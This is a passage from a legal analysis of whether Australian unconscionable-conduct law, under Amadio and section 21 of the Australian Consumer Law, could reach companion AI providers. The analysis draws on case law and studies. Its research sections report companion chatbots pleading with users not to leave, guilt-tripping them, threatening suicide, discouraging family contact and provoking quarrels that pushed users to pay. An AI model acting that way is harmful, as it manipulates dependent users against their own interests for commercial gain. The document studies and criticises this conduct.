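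Two judges of the High Court of Australia used this reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case under section 21 of the ACL about a college that removed safeguards from its enrolment process. Gordon J wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Edelman J preferred the term "systems liability" and thought it allowed a court to find a corporate state of mind without evidence about any responsible individual. Bant notes that neither judge confined the idea to the statute, and argues that two more members of the court may have endorsed Gordon J's analysis. However, the High Court has not applied the model to a claim under *Amadio*. A Victorian royal commission into Crown's casino licence had already adopted Bant's analysis in 2021.

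For companion AI, the model's main advantage is that a flag can matter even if nobody reads it. Suppose a provider's software marks a user as highly dependent and automatically raises the price of restoring that user's companion, without any employee knowing about the user. It would be odd to say that the company was unaware of a dependence it was charging for. Gordon J's reasons in *Stubbings* support the same approach to deliberate ignorance. Applying a financial services statute similar to section 21, she held that the lenders had recognised a likely vulnerability and designed their system to "immunise" themselves from knowing about it.

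The model is less helpful if the provider treats all its users alike. Offering everyone the same upgrade at the same price shows that the company intends to sell upgrades, and perhaps that it accepts that some buyers will be dependent, but not that it knew about the claimant. *Amadio* requires a disability that was evident in a particular dealing, while a system can contravene section 21 without an identified victim, so the model fits the statute more easily than it fits equity.

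### Exploitation without an exploiter, and carelessness

Bigwood and colleagues object that exploitation needs a human exploiter. That objection does not show that the user has nobody to sue, but it is stronger when the question is what the company knew. Suppose developers train a model to keep people talking, and it learns, without anyone noticing, to plead with lonely users for money. The users would suffer and the company would profit, but it would be hard to say who had exploited them.

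Most commercial products do not stay in that state for long, because people at the company choose what to measure and which version to release. Suppose managers compare two versions of a companion, learn that one earns more because dependent users cannot bring themselves to cancel, and release that version. The objection no longer applies, because the managers have made a decision for which they and the company are responsible, even though they have never met the users. If the pleading emerged by accident, the objection stops applying when a manager reads a report about the pleading and leaves it on.

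The managers still may not know about the particular claimant, and whether that matters depends on how narrowly they targeted the offer. A lender who offered ruinous mortgages only to residents of a dementia ward would not need to know their names. If a provider targets a group in which it knows nearly everyone is dependent, it comes very close to knowing that each member is. It is far from knowing this about any particular user when it makes the same offer to a million people of whom 2% are dependent.

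Bigwood and colleagues argue that judges have made the doctrine narrower than it was in *Amadio*. They propose extending it to what they call transactional neglect, which would not require exploitation. A stronger party would be liable if it carelessly failed to take reasonable steps to avoid taking unfair advantage of someone. This would cover conduct that is excused under *Kakavas*. If a support worker recorded that a user could not control their spending, and the marketing system kept sending that user offers because nobody had connected the two databases, the provider could now plead inadvertence. Under the proposal, that inadvertence would be the basis for liability.

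The proposal would not help every claimant, because the stronger party must still have sufficient knowledge of the weaker party's disadvantage. It covers only carelessness in what the company does after it knows. A provider with only a 27% flag could argue that it never knew enough for the duty to arise, and a provider that honestly never looked would have a stronger argument. To cover those companies, judges would have to make them responsible for failing to find out, which the High Court refused to do in *Kakavas*.

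## Whether the design exploited the dependence

A provider that knew about a user's special disability may still keep the user's payments if it dealt with the user fairly. Bigwood and colleagues quote Ward P's remark in *Nitopi* that "mere knowledge of a special disadvantage or disability is not enough". The claimant must also prove that the stronger party exploited the disability. For companion AI, a court would have to look at what the product did to get the user to pay and what the provider could have done to protect the user.

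### Active and passive exploitation

A person actively exploits a disability by playing on it, as Louth did when she told Diprose she would kill herself if she lost the house. Bigwood and colleagues contrast this with passive exploitation, in which the stronger party takes a benefit after deliberately omitting precautions that would have protected the weaker one. The bank in *Amadio* was largely passive, since the Amadios' son did the persuading. Wilson J thought the bank manager should have made sure the couple understood the guarantee, or recommended independent advice and given them the chance to get it.

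The stronger party may deal with someone it knows has a disability once it has taken the steps that the situation calls for, such as making sure the other person has competent advice, giving them time to think or pointing out an unusually unfair term. A provider therefore need not expel a dependent user, and doing so might hurt them badly. But Bigwood and colleagues think that a person can exploit someone while meaning them well. On that view, a founder who sincerely believes that the app helps lonely people could still exploit one of them.

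Many claims about companion AI would allege passive exploitation, in which the provider charges a dependent user the same price as everyone else and takes no special care. The precautions that would have protected the bank in Amadio do not suit this situation well, because they address a lack of understanding, and a dependent user normally knows what an upgrade costs. Like Thorne, such a user needs help to act on what they already know, and a day's delay before a large payment might help more than a longer explanation.

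Passive exploitation is also harder to prove while *Kakavas* remains good law, because the claimant must show that the provider left out the precautions deliberately or recklessly. A claimant would do better to find evidence of active pressure.

### Who has to prove it

Deane J's last step requires the stronger party to show that the dealing was fair, and the dispute over it affects how a claimant would prove exploitation. Deane J repeated the step in *Louth*, and three other judges agreed with him. Brennan J said, in Australian Contract Law's extracts from the case, that a court may infer that a gift resulted from exploitation, but that the law does not presume it and the claimant must ultimately prove it. He added that "slight evidence may be sufficient" when someone at a special disadvantage makes a substantial gift.

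Bigwood and colleagues note that Deane J was concerned with whether the stronger party had taken unfair advantage at all, whereas Brennan J assumed that it had and asked whether this had caused the gift. A provider could therefore admit that its companion AI behaved badly and still argue that the user would have bought the upgrade anyway.

Liew and Yu, who favour a full burden on the stronger party, discount Brennan J's remarks because Louth's exploitation was so obvious that the burden made no difference. Bigwood and colleagues answer that the burden cannot depend on how blatant the exploitation was. They also contrast undue influence, where the law has traditionally presumed influence in certain relationships for reasons of public policy. Ward P took a similar view in *Nitopi*, treating the so-called presumption as only an aid to weighing evidence. Bigwood and colleagues' reading seems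 better, since by their account the High Court has not decided any later case in a way that implies a full burden on the stronger party. However, lower courts still often speak of a shifting onus.

The dispute could matter more for companion AI than it did for Louth, whom Diprose's lawyers could cross-examine. Suppose a user proves that they were dependent and that the provider knew it. They spent $2,000 on virtual gifts the day after the companion begged them not to leave, and nobody at the company can explain why the model begged. If the provider has the full burden of proof, the lack of an explanation counts against it. If the provider only has to cast doubt on the inference, it could show that the user had been planning the purchase for weeks, and the user would then have to prove that the begging made a difference.

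### What happens when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence of active pressure concerns the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of records, and in more than half of the conversations in some of the longest groups. A provider can therefore often detect when a user wants to leave.

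The researchers then audited six popular apps. On each app, the language model GPT-4o played a user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's reply to each goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic that they considered emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies used such a tactic.

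The most common tactic, used in about 128 replies, was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. In about 79, the companion suggested that it would suffer, and in about 50 it described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing their arm. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users write many of the characters there, so some of the clinging may have come from those users. Replika gives each user a single companion of its own, so its 31% rate is better evidence against a provider.

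To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies, or a slightly different plain one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

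| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
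| Pleading that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large because people who received a plain goodbye hardly stayed at all. The hint worked through curiosity, while anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment was not the reason participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% replied politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

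Guilt did not explain any of the effects. This is unhelpful to a claimant who says they stayed because they felt guilty, but these participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and the researchers had expected guilt to have little effect without a closer relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but neither period is comparable to three years of daily conversation.

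These experiments provide good evidence that a companion's words can delay someone who has decided to leave. They do not show that such words can make anyone spend money, since the participants were being paid and the researchers offered them nothing to buy. Staying for another 80 seconds is also a much smaller decision than buying a house.

### Companions that ask to be looked after

A smaller study involved people more like those who might bring a claim. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, and others used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

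Several companions asked users for reassurance. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it or was only using it, and rejected her answer. When a man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

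Some companions also interfered with users' relationships with other people. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised always to be there. Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she started referring to him as her best friend. When she visited him, it sent her phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. But the woman who had nearly kept Replika said it told her to go out and talk to people, and that she would always have it. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised trial in which a relationship with an AI companion took some people's time and energy away from human relationships.

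Two accounts are more directly relevant to exploitation. A woman who used a companion app called BIMOBIMO said her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments and she would have to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay. The other woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left.

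A study of sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. Some had already written publicly about their relationships, and the volunteers chose which messages to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that providers design companions to retain users, but they studied conversations, not the companies' decisions. Their study is more useful for showing claimants what to look for in their own chat logs.

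### Ranking the features

A feature is stronger evidence of exploitation the closer it is to the payment and the more it relies on the user's impaired judgment. The best-documented features are therefore not always the most useful to a claimant.

| Feature, strongest first | What researchers found | How a court might treat it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented need or crisis | Chen and Hiniker recorded pleas for reassurance and one suicide threat | Very strong if paying is the way to end the crisis |
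| A payment prompt at a moment of distress | One woman in the same study reached a paywall during quarrels | Strong if the provider timed the prompt, and weaker if every user has the same message limit |
| Isolation from other people | Some companions in that study criticised or competed with family and partners, but at least one encouraged outside contact | Useful support, especially if the companion discouraged someone from asking for advice about spending |
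| Guilt at parting | De Freitas and colleagues found replies suggesting that the companion would suffer in about 8% of farewells on five apps | Strong when the user is cancelling a paid plan, and weak when they are going to bed |
| Warmth and memory | Chen and Hiniker's participants felt understood when a companion remembered small details | Weak, because this is what the user is buying |
| Constant availability | Their participants' companions promised to be there at any time | Very weak, because most online services are always open |

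Isolation matters beyond its effect on any one payment, because courts have long considered whether the weaker party had independent advice, and the people a companion criticises may be the only ones who would tell the user to stop spending. The claimant's logs could be direct evidence of this. If a user wrote that their sister was worried about the money, and the companion replied that the sister was jealous of their bond, the provider's own product undermined the protection that independent advice gives.

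The table omits the companion's hint that it has something more to say because that tactic is hard to classify. It kept people longest in the experiment, and readers were no more inclined to leave the app after seeing it than after a plain goodbye. But it relies on ordinary curiosity, as a television cliffhanger does, so a user would have to show more than curiosity to connect it with a special disability.

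### How close any of this comes to Louth's crisis

Louth's crisis was false, but Diprose believed it was real and that buying the house would end it. Mason CJ held that her conduct was "calculated to induce, and in fact induced" the gift.

The suicide threat on Character.AI resembles Louth's threat in its words and timing, but the character was trying to make the woman stay. It did not ask for money, and she had no payment to recover. The threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. A user had written the character, basing it on someone in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat might have fit the role.

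The quarrels on BIMOBIMO are closer to *Louth*, even though nobody threatened to die. The companion created the emergency by blocking the woman, who wanted to repair the relationship but could not keep trying without paying. Yet the daily limit would also have applied to a cheerful conversation, and her account does not show whether anyone at the company had connected the quarrels with the limit. If a claimant could prove that the company had tuned the companion to start arguments when free messages were running low, the case would be very close to *Louth*.

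A smaller false claim could also be enough to exploit the dependence if it came at the right moment. A companion might tell a dependent user that it will forget them tonight unless they upgrade, when the app keeps the memory of every free account for a year. The threat concerns what the user most fears losing, and the provider receives the payment. The sum would be far smaller than the price of a house, but that affects how much the user recovers more than whether the provider exploited them.

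### Messages that nobody planned

A provider could answer that nobody at the company wrote these messages or wanted the model to produce them. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many lovers who sulk and plead. The man whose chatbot said it was afraid of being abandoned was using ChatGPT, a general assistant. If exploitation requires a human exploiter, a stray sentence from a model does not qualify, however much it upsets the reader.

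De Freitas and colleagues reasonably infer that the tactics must be part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after only four exchanges. Their claim that some platforms "actively exploit" the social awkwardness of saying goodbye goes beyond their evidence, because the audit recorded the apps' replies and not the decisions behind them. The result for Flourish shows that a provider can build a companion that lets people leave, but it doesn't show that the other providers chose to build companions that don't.

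The answer is less convincing for the parts of an app that handle money. A model may generate a plea that nobody scripted, but people decide how many messages are free, when the upgrade screen appears and how many steps it takes to cancel. A claimant who can show that these choices caused the plea to result in a payment does not need to prove that anyone intended the plea itself.

Warmth raises a different difficulty, because users want it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a young autistic man who used Kindroid, said that his companion talked about its own autism and its own unsympathetic family. None of that was true, but it helped him, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it. He had also wanted to leave Kindroid but could not keep away, because the characters moved and spoke so convincingly. No companion had pleaded with him to stay, and a court could hardly hold that the provider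 exploited him by animating its characters well.

Barrett J's decision in *Xu v Lin*, where paid affection was part of the service, supports the same conclusion. A companion that tells a user it missed them is supplying what the user bought, and a court that treated all warmth as pressure would in effect ban the sale of companionship. But if the companion says that a user who loved it would buy the larger plan, the provider is using the affection to sell something else. The two can be hard to tell apart, as when a companion mentions in passing that it wishes it could remember more. Deane J's burden or Brennan J's inference would matter most in such cases.

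### After the provider has measured the effect

Bigwood and colleagues adopt the legal scholar John Lawrence Hill's view that an exploiter either wants a result or acts with "substantial certainty" that it will follow. A controlled test can give a provider that certainty about a message's effect. If the provider then decides to keep the message, it can no longer claim that the effect was accidental.

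What such a test proves depends on how the provider breaks down the results. Suppose a provider randomly gives users who ask to cancel either a plain goodbye or a plea from their companion to stay.

| Users who asked to cancel | Stayed after a plain goodbye | Stayed after a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged as dependent | 10% | 11% |
| Flagged as dependent | 10% | 30% |

If the provider saw only the overall result, it would know that the plea keeps customers, but a discount does that too. The breakdown shows that the plea hardly affects most users but triples the number of flagged users who stay. If a manager read that breakdown and kept the plea, a claimant could prove exploitation fairly easily.

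The figures would also help an individual claimant. Of every 30 flagged users who stayed after a plea, at least 20 would have left after a plain goodbye. On those numbers alone, the plea more likely than not caused any one of them to stay. The effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendlier chatbots was too small to support that conclusion about any single participant. The claimant would still have to prove that they were under a special disability and that the provider knew enough about it, because a flag may be wrong.

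De Freitas and colleagues found that pleading made people much more inclined to stop using the app, so a provider concerned only with its ordinary customers would have a commercial reason to remove such messages. If a provider's records show that pleading drives many customers away, and the provider keeps the messages anyway, a court might ask which customers were paying enough to make up the loss.

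Timing limits all these arguments. A test result from June is poor evidence that the provider exploited somebody in March. Timing can also help the provider, if staff discovered that the model had started sending users pleading messages and removed the behaviour within days. Published research is weaker evidence than internal results. The 2025 audit found manipulative replies in five named apps, so anyone at those companies who read it had a reason to check their own product, but that is only constructive notice rather than actual knowledge.

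### Safeguards that would answer a claim

A provider that took reasonable steps to protect a dependent user would have a good answer to a passive claim. Those steps would also help it show that the transaction was fair, whichever view of the burden of proof a court takes. They would help less against an active claim, just as Louth could not have defended herself by arguing that she had asked for a modest house.

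A spending limit is the simplest protection. It would prevent the most ruinous purchases, and the provider could apply it to every account without reading anyone's messages. An increase should take effect only after a delay, because the limit would do little if a user could raise it during a quarrel with the companion.

A cooling-off period serves the same purpose for a single large payment by letting the user reconsider when they are calmer, but it could fail. In *Louth*, Diprose had plenty of time to think about the house and still bought it because he went on believing in the crisis. A day's delay would not protect a user whose companion spent the day asking why they were hesitating, so the provider would have to stop the companion from mentioning the purchase until the user had decided.

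Easy exit has the best evidence. In a randomised experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who received a plain goodbye left soonest. The experiment tested exactly the change a provider would make, but it measured time and not money, and none of the participants was known to be dependent. Flourish's 200 replies suggest that a working app can apply the change consistently. Chen and Hiniker also recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. They cite the American dating company Match Group, which had used notifications about interested admirers to sell subscriptions. A regulator ordered the company to make its disclosures clearer and cancellation simpler, but Chen and Hiniker do not report whether users were better off afterwards.

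Referral to human help comes closest to the independent advice that courts value. The referral would have to connect the user with somebody who could discuss the spending. A telephone number at the bottom of a settings page would look like a formality, as the certificates in *Stubbings* did. Because a dependent user may be unable to act on good advice, a referral would protect the provider better if the provider also delayed taking the next large payment until the user had had time to get help.

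Neither study tested spending limits, cooling-off periods or referral, so a provider that relied on these measures would need its own results. It could randomly choose half of its flagged users, make them wait overnight before any purchase above $100, and count how many still wanted to buy in the morning. If nearly all did, the delay would have little effect, and the provider could say so in court. If 40% changed their minds, the provider would have good evidence that the delay protected people, and would find it very hard to defend removing the delay because sales had fallen.

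## Judging the whole system under consumer law

Section 21 of the ACL lets a court judge how a business operates as well as how it treated one customer. The ACCC relied on it in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), where the High Court of Australia upheld a ruling that Captain Cook College had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two protections for students in 2015 because its enrolments were falling. The ACCC did not have to prove that any particular student was under a special disability. A companion AI provider that dropped an overnight delay on large purchases because sales had fallen would be acting much like the college.

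### What sections 20, 21 and 22 do

Section 20, which applies the judge-made law to trade or commerce, adds little to the *Amadio* test. Robert French, then a Federal Court judge, read an earlier version of the section as covering conduct for which a court of equity would have granted relief. A user who relies on section 20 must therefore meet the whole test.

Section 21 is wider. It prohibits conduct in connection with the supply of goods or services that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable", and under section 21(4), judge-made law does not limit this prohibition. A court may consider how a supplier carries out a contract as well as how it obtained the contract. Cheong and Zou point out that this covers automated renewals and changes to prices or services after sign-up. A user who became dependent in their second year of membership would not have to show that each monthly charge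 was a new transaction.

Section 22 lists matters for the court to weigh, including the parties' bargaining strength, the customer's ability to understand the documents, the price of similar services elsewhere and the supplier's good faith. Two others seem especially relevant to companion AI: whether the supplier used pressure or unfair tactics, and whether it unreasonably failed to disclose a risk that it should have known customers would not see. If a provider's own tests show that a companion's pleas stop dependent users from cancelling, the provider knows about a risk that those users probably don't.

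The ACCC can sue under either section and ask for penalties. Customers who have lost money can claim compensation, and anyone can apply for an injunction, even if they have lost nothing. Few users of companion AI will have lost enough to justify the cost of a trial, so the ACCC is the most likely to sue. It can also compel a company to produce documents before deciding whether to sue.

Section 21(4) also allows a court to find "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" unconscionable without identifying anyone it disadvantaged. According to the official explanation of the bill, Parliament wanted courts to focus on the conduct, not the characteristics of a possible victim. Gordon J explained in *Productivity Partners* that a system is a company's internal way of working, while a pattern is repetition that an outsider can observe. Her examples of evidence include staff scripts, pay criteria,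 complaints, users' experiences and the default settings of automated programs.

Judging the whole system avoids having to prove that a provider knew which of its flagged users were dependent. Under section 21, the ACCC could argue, without identifying any individual user, that it is unconscionable to run a system that takes money from thousands of dependent people.

### What Captain Cook College did

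The college sold online diplomas that cost up to $20,000. Under a loan scheme, the Commonwealth paid the fees directly to the college, and the student owed the Commonwealth that amount plus 20%. The student incurred the debt at a census date, which the college set two weeks after each unit began. The college could keep the fee even if the student never opened the course.

The college recruited most students through agents, who earned 20% of the fee once a student passed the census dates. It knew this created two risks. Agents might mislead people, offer them free laptops or fill in their forms for them. They might also enrol people who could not do the course because they read poorly or had no computer.

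Until September 2015 the college had two protections against this. An admissions officer telephoned each applicant about two days after they applied, when the agent was no longer with them, to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. Before the first census date, staff also withdrew students who had not taken part online and could not be reached. In May 2015 about half of all students were leaving before that date, largely because of these withdrawals. The college also knew that at a partner's online campus, which did not withdraw such students, about 85% of students had passed the first census date without ever logging in.

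Agents complained that the process was too difficult and took their recruits to other colleges. On 7 September the college let agents start the checking call themselves, while they were with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing students it could not reach.

| | Ten months before the change | Three months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
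| Of those, share that never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Of those, share that completed no unit of competency | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

One support officer could reach only about 10% of the 400 to 500 students assigned to her. The college stopped enrolling students in December, after the government capped its loans, but it kept claiming fees for existing students until September 2016.

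### Why the college and its executive lost

The college argued that the trial judge should have gone through every matter in section 22 and counted the absent ones in its favour. The judges held that a court need only consider the matters that apply.

The college's more important argument was that it had never intended its agents to misbehave, and that section 21 does not punish a company for carelessness or an imperfect system. Gageler CJ and Jagot J answered that a court can consider reasonably foreseeable harm even if nobody intended it. They added that the college knew misconduct and unsuitable enrolments were already happening regularly, so these were more than risks.

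Edelman J went further and held that the college did intend the unsuitable enrolments, because they were its means of making more money. He compared the college to someone who flies to Manchester to escape pursuit, and who intends to go there even if it is the last place they want to be. Gordon J likewise inferred the college's intention from how it had redesigned the process.

The ACCC also sued Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, because the ACL allows penalties against anyone "knowingly concerned" in a breach. Wills argued that he was not liable unless he knew that the conduct was against conscience. The judges held that he only had to know the facts that made it against conscience. He had attended meetings about the partner campus and chaired the management meeting where the new process was discussed. Wills did not give evidence. The judges found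 him liable from the day the changes began, ten weeks earlier than the Full Federal Court had.

A product manager at a companion AI provider could be liable in the same way. If the manager had read results showing that a purchase delay was protecting dependent users and approved its removal to increase sales, believing this was lawful would be no defence. A manager who never saw those results would be much harder to hold liable.

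### How far the case fits companion AI

The provider that removes its overnight delay is the closest match to Captain Cook College. If its records show that the delay was protecting dependent users, then, like the college, it knew about the harm, had a protection that worked and removed it for money. It could not rely on its remaining safeguards unless they gave users similar protection. The college still had a complaints register, training for agents and contracts that required agents to behave properly, but the courts found these inadequate.

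Harm would be harder to prove with companion AI than with the college, where most of the later students never logged in and so got nothing for their debt. A companion AI user may log in every night and value the conversation. Heavy use could mean that the user is dependent or simply likes the product, so the ACCC would need evidence about spending, failed attempts to leave and the effect on users' lives.

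The college's agents also did things that almost anyone would call wrong, such as enrolling people who had no computer. People agree less about whether it is wrong for a companion to tell a user it missed them. A court would first have to decide which of a companion's ordinary features its provider was wrong to leave unchecked.

Many providers may never have had a safeguard to remove, so they would have no comparison like the one in the college's records, which showed what its safeguards achieved. Gordon J said that a court may consider a supplier's failure to protect customers from a known risk that its business model creates and from which it benefits. That would cover a provider that studied dependence among its users and did nothing. But she said only that a court may do this "in an appropriate case", and the college's conduct was worse because it had removed safeguards it already had.

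The reason for the change also matters. The trial judge said the situation would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. A provider might remove a delay because it distressed grieving users, or replace it with a spending limit that it honestly thought would work better. If its staff discussed only revenue in their internal messages that month, a court is unlikely to believe that the provider acted for either reason.

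### Whether section 21 requires a special disability

In *ACCC v Quantum Housing* (2021), the Full Federal Court disagreed with the trial judge and held that section 21 does not require some vulnerability or disadvantage for the company to exploit. Quantum Housing had misled and pressured investors in a subsidised rental housing scheme into using property managers with which it had commercial links. Cheong and Zou cite the decision for the wider point that the statutory rule can develop independently of equity.

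The High Court has not settled in a single majority judgment whether the prohibition requires an individual to have a special disadvantage. In *Productivity Partners*, Gageler CJ and Jagot J did not address the question directly. Gordon J said that special disadvantage is not necessary, and Edelman J thought the legislative history showed that Parliament meant to remove the requirement. A claimant can therefore rely on *Quantum Housing* with some confidence.

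The law is less clear about what the claimant must prove instead. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), the High Court split four to three over a similar provision for financial services. Kobelt ran a store in a remote part of South Australia and sold used cars on credit to Aboriginal customers, many of them poor and unable to read well. They gave him their bank cards and PINs, and he withdrew their income to pay what they owed. The majority held that this was not unconscionable, partly because the arrangement was convenient and suited the customers' preferences and cultural practices. The dissenting judges thought he had exploited his customers.

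The majority did not agree on the test either. Keane J thought unconscionable conduct involves exploitation and a "high level of moral obloquy", meaning serious moral blame. Gageler J had once used that phrase but now regretted it, because it might suggest that the wrongdoer must know they are doing wrong. He instead asked whether the conduct was so far outside society's norms of acceptable commercial behaviour that it deserved condemnation.

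*Kobelt* helps a provider because many users would say that their companion suits them. The ACCC's best reply is that the majority in that case relied on what the customers wanted, and a user who has cancelled four times and returned each time after a plea from the companion has at least given mixed evidence of what they want.

### The poker machine case

The Federal Court of Australia's *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018) shows how a claim about a product's design can fail. Shonica Guy sued Crown and the manufacturer Aristocrat over a poker machine called Dolphin Treasure. *Pokies addict loses case against Crown Melbourne* (Livingstone, 2018) reports that she had once been addicted to such machines. She wanted fairly designed machines and clear information about the chances of winning, and did not ask for damages.

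Guy complained of five features of the machine. The fifth reel had 44 stopping positions instead of 30, and the symbols were unevenly spread across the reels. She also objected to the wording about how much the machine returned to players. The other two features together meant that a gambler who bet 20 credits across 20 lines might win back only two, yet the machine would play the lights and sounds of a win. Guy argued that these features misled gamblers and exploited "vulnerable players", whom she defined as people habituated or addicted to poker machines or at risk of becoming so.

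Mortimer J rejected the whole case. The section 20 claim failed because Guy had not identified anyone Crown or Aristocrat had exploited. Guy gave no evidence that she had ever been to Crown's casino, and one of her witnesses had gambled there only in 2002, before these machines arrived.

The judge also found no special disadvantage. She accepted two experts' opinion that people with a gambling disorder can still make voluntary decisions in their own interests. The experts pointed to the many choices gambling involves, such as finding cash, travelling to the venue and choosing a machine. The judge held that "impaired" control was not enough, but left open the possibility that an identified person with a diagnosed disorder could succeed.

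The section 21 claim failed for two main reasons. First, Victoria's gambling regulator had approved the machine under detailed rules that included fairness standards, and Crown gave gamblers brochures and trained its staff to help those in difficulty. Second, Guy's case about vulnerable players was hypothetical, and the judge held that a claimant relying on section 21(4) must still prove that a business exploited an actual group of people.

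Guy's lawyers had also left gaps in the evidence. Natalie Bryant, who worked on game design at Aristocrat, testified that the company would not build in anything it thought would harm people. The lawyers did not challenge that answer or suggest to her that the designers had set out to exploit anyone. In closing, they relied on research into near misses, where a machine shows a result very close to a winning one, but the judge refused to consider it because it was not in their formal claim. She did not decide whether the machine's design contributed to addiction.

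### What a companion AI claim would need to do better

The claimant should define the group by what its members did, for example as everyone who asked to cancel a paid plan between two dates, received a plea from the companion and went on paying. The provider could count those people from its own records. Defining the group as "vulnerable users" would invite the same criticism that Guy's definition received.

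Although section 21 does not require an identified victim, the claimant should also present several real users, with dated messages and payments, to show that the harm happened. Crown trained staff to look for 13 signs of trouble, including long sessions without a break and frequent trips to the cash machine, and Mortimer J accepted that Crown could identify a group of people who were struggling to control their gambling. The claimant could use a provider's classifier to show that the provider could also identify a group of struggling users.

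The evidence about design needs the most work. The claim should name each tactic from the start, so that research such as De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells is relevant. The claimant's lawyers should obtain the provider's test results and question the people who chose the design about them. Mortimer J noted that Crown and Aristocrat treated vulnerable gamblers no differently from anyone else. If a companion pleads more with users whom the software has marked as dependent, its provider would not have that defence.

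Some of the reasoning in *Guy* helps providers less than it helped Crown. A provider is unlikely to have a regulator's prior approval for each version of its companion. Someone who is already talking to the companion at home and can buy an upgrade with one tap also has fewer of the choices the experts listed. But a provider that clearly displays what users have spent, and has staff who contact those in trouble, could argue that it does much the same as Crown did.

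*Guy* may also help a claimant sue the company that built the product. Aristocrat argued that section 21 did not apply to it because Crown, not Aristocrat, dealt with the gamblers. Mortimer J disagreed because Aristocrat designed and configured the machines and intended the public to use them. A developer that builds a companion for another brand to sell is in a similar position. The maker of a general language model is less like Aristocrat, unless it designed the feature that caused the harm.

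### The case for the statute, and its uncertainty

Cheong and Zou argue that section 21 suits automated dealings better than equity does. The people who program a machine learning system may not be able to predict what it will do, the business that uses it may not understand it, and the customer can't question it. They think judges could still apply equity by asking whether the business should have known that its system would probably harm a class of customers. But that would stretch the knowledge test, and they think the statute already addresses the problem more directly.

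Their example is a travel insurer whose software sets prices unpredictably and leaves no record of how it reached them. They argue that a court could find the insurer's whole system unconscionable because the insurer used the software without proper safeguards, even if nobody there meant to overcharge anyone. The same argument would cover a companion AI that had learned to plead with lonely users because this kept them paying.

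Cheong and Zou are right that the statute makes it easier to sue over a system, but they may underestimate how much the claimant must prove. They write that a court can find unconscionability in the "mere fact" that a firm's practices would foreseeably lead to the exploitation of vulnerable consumers. Captain Cook College went further, because it knew about the harm and removed protections that worked. Cheong and Zou themselves cite Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant's observation that a culpable state of mind still plays a key role in the cases. A start-up that deployed a chatbot without thinking about dependence would be much harder to sue successfully than the college.

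The word "unconscionable" is also vague. Edelman J repeated a scholar's joke that it is about as useful as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. Steward J asked how a judge is supposed to discover society's norms in a country where people hold many different ones. He thought unconscionable conduct must still involve serious moral blame, which Gageler J had denied in *Kobelt*. Even in *Productivity Partners*, one of the three Full Federal Court judges would have found for the college.

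This uncertainty is worse for companion AI because the industry is too new to have settled standards. Judges might disagree about whether a companion that sulks when its user leaves is a character in a game or a sales technique aimed at lonely people. The trial judge in *Productivity Partners* rejected the argument that a practice is acceptable because everyone in the industry follows it, so a provider could not defend messages that plead with users just by pointing to its rivals. But section 21 covers only conduct bad enough to offend conscience, which excludes a practice that is merely unfair, even if the unfair trading law of 2026 covers it.

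## Other legal routes when the test fails

A user may lose under both *Amadio* and section 21 if the provider never found out that its customers were becoming dependent, and its sales methods were unfair but not unconscionable. Undue influence, an older equitable doctrine, might still help that user. Two statutes that the Australian Parliament passed in 2026 might also help, though neither applies yet.

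### Undue influence, and whose influence it is

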